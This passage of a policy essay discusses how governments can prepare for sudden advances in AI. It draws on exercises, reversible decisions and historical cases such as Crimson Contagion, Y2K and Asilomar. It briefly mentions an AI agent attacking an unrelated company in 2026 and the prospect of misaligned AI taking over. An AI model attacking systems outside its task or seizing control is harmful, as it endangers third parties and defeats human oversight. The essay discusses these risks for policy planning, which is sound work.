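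Marchant admits that it is harder to get companies to follow voluntary guidelines that would reduce their profits. Companies developing self-improving AI face this problem, since one that slows down may lose its lead. Soft law is therefore better suited to incident reports and technical standards than to limits on the speed of development. It can also prepare for binding law, because legislators could make a tested voluntary practice mandatory much faster than they could devise a new rule.

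### Exercises and permanent experts

Exercises reveal problems that are hard to see in a written plan. RAND, an American research organisation, ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which players acted as the president's main security advisers. In the scenario, China exploited American anger about AI and lost jobs, then attacked AI facilities. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, and found that state and local officials might have to act first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

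The players included law students and academics as well as former officials, so the games are weak evidence of how a real government would perform. But a serving official could find the same problems in an afternoon, and fixing a contact list takes very little effort.

An exercise can also prepare people for the wrong event. In 2024 CISA ran one for more than 50 experts from government and industry. According to SecurityWeek, they practised responding to incidents that threatened an AI system, or other systems that depended on it or that it had created. Those incidents don't seem to include an AI agent attacking an unrelated company, as happened in July 2026. Organisers could reduce this risk by changing the scenario each time and sometimes letting outsiders choose it. An exercise also achieves little if nobody has to fix the faults it reveals, so each one should end with a named official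 being given a deadline to fix them.

Governments need experts on the technology in place before a crisis starts, because hiring them during one would take months and the companies involved would be competing for them. Permanent experts can judge whether a company's warning is serious, keep plans up to date and tell ministers which options would work. Britain's AI Security Institute and the NIST centre that helped write the October guidance both do some of this work. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment organisation that works with US intelligence agencies, says few organisations are prepared to respond when AI fails.

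Permanent teams are easy to cut when nothing seems to be happening. In 1995 the US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on new technologies and cost about $22 million a year. Long fixed budgets would help protect such teams. Experts can also become too close to the companies they watch, particularly if they hope to work there later. A waiting period before staff can join an AI company would help with this, though it might make hiring harder.

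### Keeping decisions cheap to reverse

Collingridge thought governments should expect to be wrong, so in *The Social Control of Technology* he favored decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. Better forecasts would still help, but the policy wouldn't depend on them.

Keeping a decision reversible usually costs money. Suppose a benefits office could replace most of its staff with AI. Dismissing everyone would save $50 million a year, while keeping a small trained team and the old procedures would save $40 million. If the AI failed, rebuilding the office would cost $200 million from nothing, or $20 million with the team still there. Keeping the team gives up $10 million a year to avoid a possible extra loss of $180 million, so it is the better choice if the chance of failure is above about 5.6% a year (10 ÷ 180).

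The agencies gave similar advice in the May guidance on AI agents, which TinyFish quotes as telling organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and tests improve. An organisation under pressure to cut costs may do the opposite, because the savings are visible every year and the failure might never happen. A reversal can also become harder without anyone intending it. The small team in the example would gradually forget how to run the office unless it practised.

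Some decisions can't be reversed. Wasil and colleagues note that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. In such cases, Collingridge's remedy is a reason to take smaller steps, such as giving a few outside researchers access first. The drawback is that other people have to wait for any benefits from the model, including better defences.

### What a very fast transition would require

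Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask what policy would need if AI far more capable than people were on its way. They don't argue that it is. They try to identify changes of emphasis that people with different political views could all accept, and call this a "vector field" approach, because it gives a direction of change from many starting points. Several items on their list concern how governments make decisions:

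- **Understanding:** decision-makers have technical knowledge, sound judgement and the ability to think a new situation through from the beginning.
- **Speed and decisiveness:** governments can decide and act quickly, even worldwide, or can slow the technology enough for slower institutions to cope.
- **Adaptability:** laws, norms and principles can change to fit new circumstances.
- **Non-turbulence:** political systems stay orderly and limit the disruption.
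- **Conditional stabilisation:** if a failure of international cooperation would otherwise lead to catastrophe, somebody can take drastic measures in time.

The rest of the list covers AI safety, faster access to AI's benefits, a share of those benefits for everyone, protection for digital minds, and limits on creating new minds. Those limits would address the problem of people copying emulations to win elections.

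These aims can conflict. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that changing constitutions quickly may be desirable, but also warn about badly designed regulation "rushed through in haste". A government able to rewrite its constitution in a week could remove the limits on its own power just as quickly. Drastic measures to stabilise the world might require intensive global surveillance, which would be even harder to give up than an ordinary emergency power.

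Slowing the technology, where possible, is safer than speeding up government, because courts and legislatures can keep their usual checks. A waiting period between AI models could do this, but only if governments can enforce it and rivals accept similar limits, and neither is true yet. Until then, a narrow standby power with a short expiry date would let governments act somewhat faster, at much less risk than a general power to act quickly.

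The list's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how far governments should go in each direction. One government could give its leader sweeping powers and another could hire twenty engineers, and both could claim to follow the list. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that others still have to develop concrete proposals, and that these will depend on each government's abilities and political limits.

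## Does preparing early work, and when is it better to wait?

Governments need some evidence that preparation works before they pay for it, and the record is mixed. American officials once rehearsed for a disaster five months before it happened, but they also spent a decade studying the consequences of a breakthrough that never came.

### A pandemic rehearsal in 2019

From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed its response to a pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. Participants came from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carried a new influenza virus out of China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The exercise started at the point in the scenario 47 days after that case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

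HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists the problems that came up in the exercise. HHS was supposed to lead the response, but it couldn't give orders to other departments or pay them for their help. It would have needed more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies, but it had no fund for this. American factories couldn't make enough masks, needles or syringes. HHS and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used different information systems and sent separate briefings to the White House. States struggled to request supplies because there was no standard way to do it.

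Much of this happened again in 2020. Officials confirmed the first American case of Covid-19 on 20 January, the month HHS issued its report. Forty-six days passed before the president signed a law providing about $8 billion in emergency money. In March, FEMA took over coordination of the response from HHS, and hospitals ran short of masks.

The Trump administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons, according to a New York Times report relayed by HuffPost. It had not had much time, since HHS's covering letter is dated 9 December, almost four months after the exercise. New mask factories would have taken longer than that to build, but officials could have agreed on a single White House briefing within weeks. Some of the confusion also predated the exercise, since participants in earlier events of the same series hadn't known whether the main disaster relief law covered a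 pandemic.

The exercise may still have helped its participants. Dozens of staff from Connecticut's public health department took part, and many of them later led the state's response to Covid-19, according to GovTech. Nobody knows how much difference this made. Crimson Contagion is good evidence that a rehearsal can find real faults, but officials fixed so few of them beforehand that we can't tell whether fixing them would have saved lives.

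### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

In October 2019, a group of health security organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5, but then had one of the highest Covid-19 death rates of any rich country.

The index looked better in later comparisons with death rates than in early ones, which seemed to discredit it. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found only a weak correlation (0.31) between countries' scores and their deaths per million up to July 2020. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and Britain, those with higher scores at first had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end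 of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

Well-prepared countries seemed to do worse partly because they count their dead more completely. Suppose two countries each lose 100 people per 100,000, but one records 90 of those deaths and the other 45. The first appears to have twice the death rate. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) attribute the odd early results largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in highly developed countries. When *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for incomplete records and age, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with about a 10% lower death rate 300 days after a country's first case, with an uncertainty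 range from no difference to almost 20% lower.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared 59 countries by excess deaths, the number above what earlier years would have predicted. Higher scores on the index went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly lost statistical significance when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately. The index may therefore largely measure wealth and strong institutions. However, splitting the sample also makes a real effect harder to detect. They also used the 2021 edition of the index, so this wasn't a clean test of a forecast made beforehand.

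Only two of the six parts of the score had a clear link with lower excess mortality in 2021: early detection and a country's general risk environment, which includes political stability. Preparedness probably helped somewhat, but a score can't show whether a government will use the abilities it has.

### The year-2000 repairs

Programmers had much more warning of the year-2000 fault in computer dates. Companies and governments spent several years correcting or replacing their software, at an estimated cost of around $100 billion in the United States alone. In 1998 President Bill Clinton appointed a council to coordinate the work. Congress also encouraged companies to share what they learned by limiting lawsuits over what they disclosed about their repairs.

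Very little failed on the night. The Pentagon could not process images from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Engineers knew the problem was real because they could set a computer's clock forward and watch the software fail, but they couldn't know how much of the spending was necessary. Critics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin have pointed out that countries and small firms that did little also had few problems. This is a serious argument, though many of those countries and firms depended less on computers or used software that its suppliers had already corrected elsewhere. Waiting for failures and then fixing them would have been reasonable for a program that printed the wrong date on a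 letter, but reckless for one that ran a power station.

The programmers had a fixed deadline, a known fault and a way to test each repair. Sudden unemployment has no set date, but it comes closest to meeting those conditions because states can test their payment systems with simulated claims. Nobody can run a comparable test of a law on brain emulation.

### Asilomar and the rules for recombinant DNA

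In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed rules in June 1976.

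The rules took 23 months from Berg's letter, but the delay did little harm because scientists held back the most worrying experiments in the meantime. They could wait because few laboratories had the technique, most of those relied on public money, and hardly any company had a product at stake. Developers of advanced AI are in a very different position because they compete for customers and investors.

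No known outbreak has come from these experiments, which could mean that the rules worked or that the danger was small. The lack of outbreaks even after the NIH began to relax the rules in 1978 suggests that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. The precautions probably did little harm, because the NIH could loosen them without a vote in Congress. The first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, reached the American market in 1982.

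### Preparing for nanotechnology

Eric Drexler's warnings about self-replicating machines had some influence on American policy. In its 2003 law to fund nanotechnology, Congress also called for research on the technology's social and ethical effects. It requested a study of whether the country needed rules for self-replicating machines and for the use of nanotechnology in developing AI.

In 2005 the National Science Foundation funded two research centres on nanotechnology and society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Social scientists worked alongside laboratory researchers, and members of the public discussed possible futures, such as one in which people use technology to improve the human body. The centres together cost roughly $2 million a year at first, when the federal government spent more than $1 billion a year on nanotechnology. They closed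 about a decade later.

Nobody built the assembler. Companies instead used very small particles in products such as sunscreen and odour-resistant socks. The main worry was that the particles might be toxic, and regulators dealt with it mostly under existing chemicals laws.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in *If and Then* (2007) that speculation of this kind wastes scarce ethical attention on futures that may never happen. Someone who spends a year studying self-copying machines can't spend that year studying the particles already on sale. But $2 million a year was a small price for insurance, and some of the researchers later applied their methods to other new technologies. Because the breakthrough didn't come, nobody found out whether officials would have listened to the researchers.

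### Why success is hard to prove

When a government prepares and nothing bad happens, the result is little help in telling whether the preparation was useful or needless. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening without preparation and a 5% chance with it. Preparing halves the risk, but it raises the chance of avoiding disaster only from 90% to 95%, so one case without a disaster is almost no evidence that the preparation worked. Even over 20 such cases, the government would expect one disaster with preparation and two without, and luck could easily produce that difference.

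Better evidence comes from testing parts of a system, as programmers did before 2000, or from removing a precaution and watching what happens, as the NIH did. It can also come from comparing places that made different choices. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more safety data. Doctors in West Germany and many other countries were already prescribing it, and about 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects, very few of them in the United States. If every country had refused the drug, Kelsey might have seemed to be keeping a useful medicine from patients.

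A sudden jump in AI capability might not allow such a comparison. If an AI system spread worldwide in a day, there would be no unaffected countries to study, and a government can't safely remove a precaution against irreversible harm to see whether it was needed.

### When does waiting pay?

In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that people misread the gap between technology and law. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A company that can build a factory now or next year benefits from being able to wait, because by next year it will know more about demand. A regulator that waits can also learn which problems are real before it writes the rules.

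Suppose a new technology has a 40% chance of causing $100 million of harm and is otherwise harmless. A rule that prevents the harm costs companies $30 million. If the government had to act now or never, it should impose the rule, because the expected harm is $40 million. But it could wait a year, find out whether the technology is harmful, and impose the rule only if it is.

| Situation | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
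|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million of harm occurs before the rule takes effect | $30 million | $20 million | Wait |
| The law is slow, so $60 million of harm occurs first | $30 million | $36 million | Act |
| The harm is irreversible once it starts, so all $100 million occurs | $30 million | $40 million | Act |
| The law is slow, but a $1 million draft limits the early harm to $20 million | $30 million | $21 million | Draft the rule, then wait |

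In the first row, waiting costs $20 million, which is 40% of the combined $50 million for the rule and the early harm. In the third row, waiting would save the government the price of the rule, because the rule could no longer help. Waiting is better as long as the early harm stays below $45 million. A short response window makes the early harm more likely to exceed that amount, because more of the harm occurs before the rule takes effect.

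The last row is the most useful for events whose timing nobody can predict. Drafting a law, training staff and collecting data don't commit a government to a restriction, so they keep the option open and make it more valuable. An expiry clause has a similar effect. If half of the rule's cost fell after the first year and the government could cancel the rule once the technology proved harmless, acting now would cost $21 million on average, almost the same as the cost of waiting in the first row.

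Waiting is also worthwhile only if it produces information. If the technology looked harmless for ten years and then did its damage in a week, the government would learn nothing by waiting a year. Acting later can be harder too, because opposition to a rule grows as more companies depend on the technology.

When people say AI is too dangerous for policymakers to wait, Rinehart replies that regulators already have powers they can use, such as product recalls and consumer protection law. He counts more than 500 AI-related federal rules, standards and other documents. For threats to humanity's existence, he thinks detection matters more than prevention. That is reasonable if officials have time to act on what they detect, but detection is of little use if policy takes too long to change.

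### The damage from hasty laws

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that new technology rarely needs new law. Fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and courts can apply the old rules on negligence, contracts and defective products to cases that nobody foresaw. In his view, legislatures know too little to write good rules in advance, so innovation should be legal by default and restricted only after demonstrated harm.

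His best example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish people who hacked into computers, mainly the government's. In 1996 Congress extended the law to essentially every computer connected to the internet. The law also forbade people to "exceed" their authorised access, and as computers became common at work, prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked social media there had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, by six votes to three.

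This is a strong warning against vague criminal laws, but it also shows how slow courts can be. They took 25 years after the 1996 amendment to settle what the law meant, because judges have to wait for someone to bring the right case. Courts may adapt old rules well when technology changes gradually, but if a decade of progress took one year, the first important ruling might concern systems that no one used any more.

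Dickinson also worries about who writes new laws. In 2018, California's legislature rushed through a privacy law to head off a stricter ballot measure, using some wording from lobbyists. Large technology companies could afford to comply more easily than smaller rivals. Dickinson admits that the law gave people meaningful new rights. His concern is another reason to draft laws before a crisis.

He prefers broad standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care, to precise rules that new technology can make obsolete. But people can't always tell what a broad standard requires. In 1995 Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and three years later the state's highest court struck the law down as too vague.

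The biggest weakness in Dickinson's case is that it relies on remedies after the event. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, a court can't recover most of the money, so the threat of a lawsuit won't make the company careful enough. No payment can undo a war or an engineered pandemic. Much of the preparation described earlier also isn't the kind of law he criticises. Faster unemployment payments, for instance, help people regardless of which technology eliminated their jobs.

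### Does the law really lag behind?

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, objects to the idea of a race between law and technology. In *The Ethics of Invention* (2016) and other work, she argues that law shapes a technology from the beginning by deciding who can own it, who pays for accidents and which research gets public money. In 1980, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a living bacterium. The ruling gave investors a much better reason to fund biotechnology companies and so helped create the industry that legislators later had to regulate.

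Jasanoff has also criticised Asilomar as a model. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), which she wrote with Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, argues that the scientists there narrowed the subject to laboratory safety. The meeting left out biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes, and the public had little say in what counted as a risk. Rules can therefore be ready in time and still cover too few of the issues.

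Jasanoff's argument weakens the case for waiting, because a government that passes no new law keeps the existing rules in place, and those rules favour somebody. With brain emulations, they would probably favour the owner. But policy still lags behind technology. However much older laws had shaped the companies that built ChatGPT, the EU could not enforce its rules on general-purpose AI until 44 months after the chatbot's release.

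### Can we leave the hard problems to better AI?

Some people who expect superintelligence think the only preparation that matters is making sure the AI shares human goals. They argue that an AI without those goals will take over and make other plans useless, and that people can ask an AI with them to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. Anyone who expects AI to find new drugs much faster soon has little reason to spend more on searching by hand now, because the results would matter only until the AI arrived.

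Their main objection is that some problems will arrive before AI is capable enough to help solve them. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or company, because people who already hold some power need less help than an AI acting alone. The group would then control the more capable AI that came later, and nobody else could use it to restore the previous balance of power. AI could also damage public debate before it was good enough to help repair it.

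The chance to settle some other problems comes well before the problems themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to the Outer Space Treaty, which has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, and expect major new agreements by around 2027. Countries are now setting the first norms for autonomous weapons. Treaty negotiations and leaders' terms both last years, and better AI wouldn't necessarily shorten either by much.

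Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each value wealth by its square root, so four times as much wealth is worth only twice as much to them. A guaranteed fifth of the world's future wealth is then worth 0.45 (√0.2) to a country, while a one-in-five chance of all of it is worth only 0.2. A country with those odds should gladly agree that the winner will leave the loser a fifth. But if it wins, keeping everything is worth 1 and honoring the promise is worth 0.89 (√0.8), so it has a reason to break the deal. An early agreement would need some way to bind the winner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible is very hard.

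Governments can also affect how soon they get useful advice from AI. American and British civil servants who do sensitive work can't easily use the most powerful AI available to the public. Changing the purchasing and security rules now could save months when delays matter a great deal. Officials would also have to learn when to trust the advice, and politicians who ignore human experts may ignore AI too, even if its advice is better.

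MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave most work on nanotechnology until later but keep a few experts on the subject. They treat digital minds as more urgent because early laws could set lasting precedents. They suggest that governments could already ban attempts to simulate a living person without consent.
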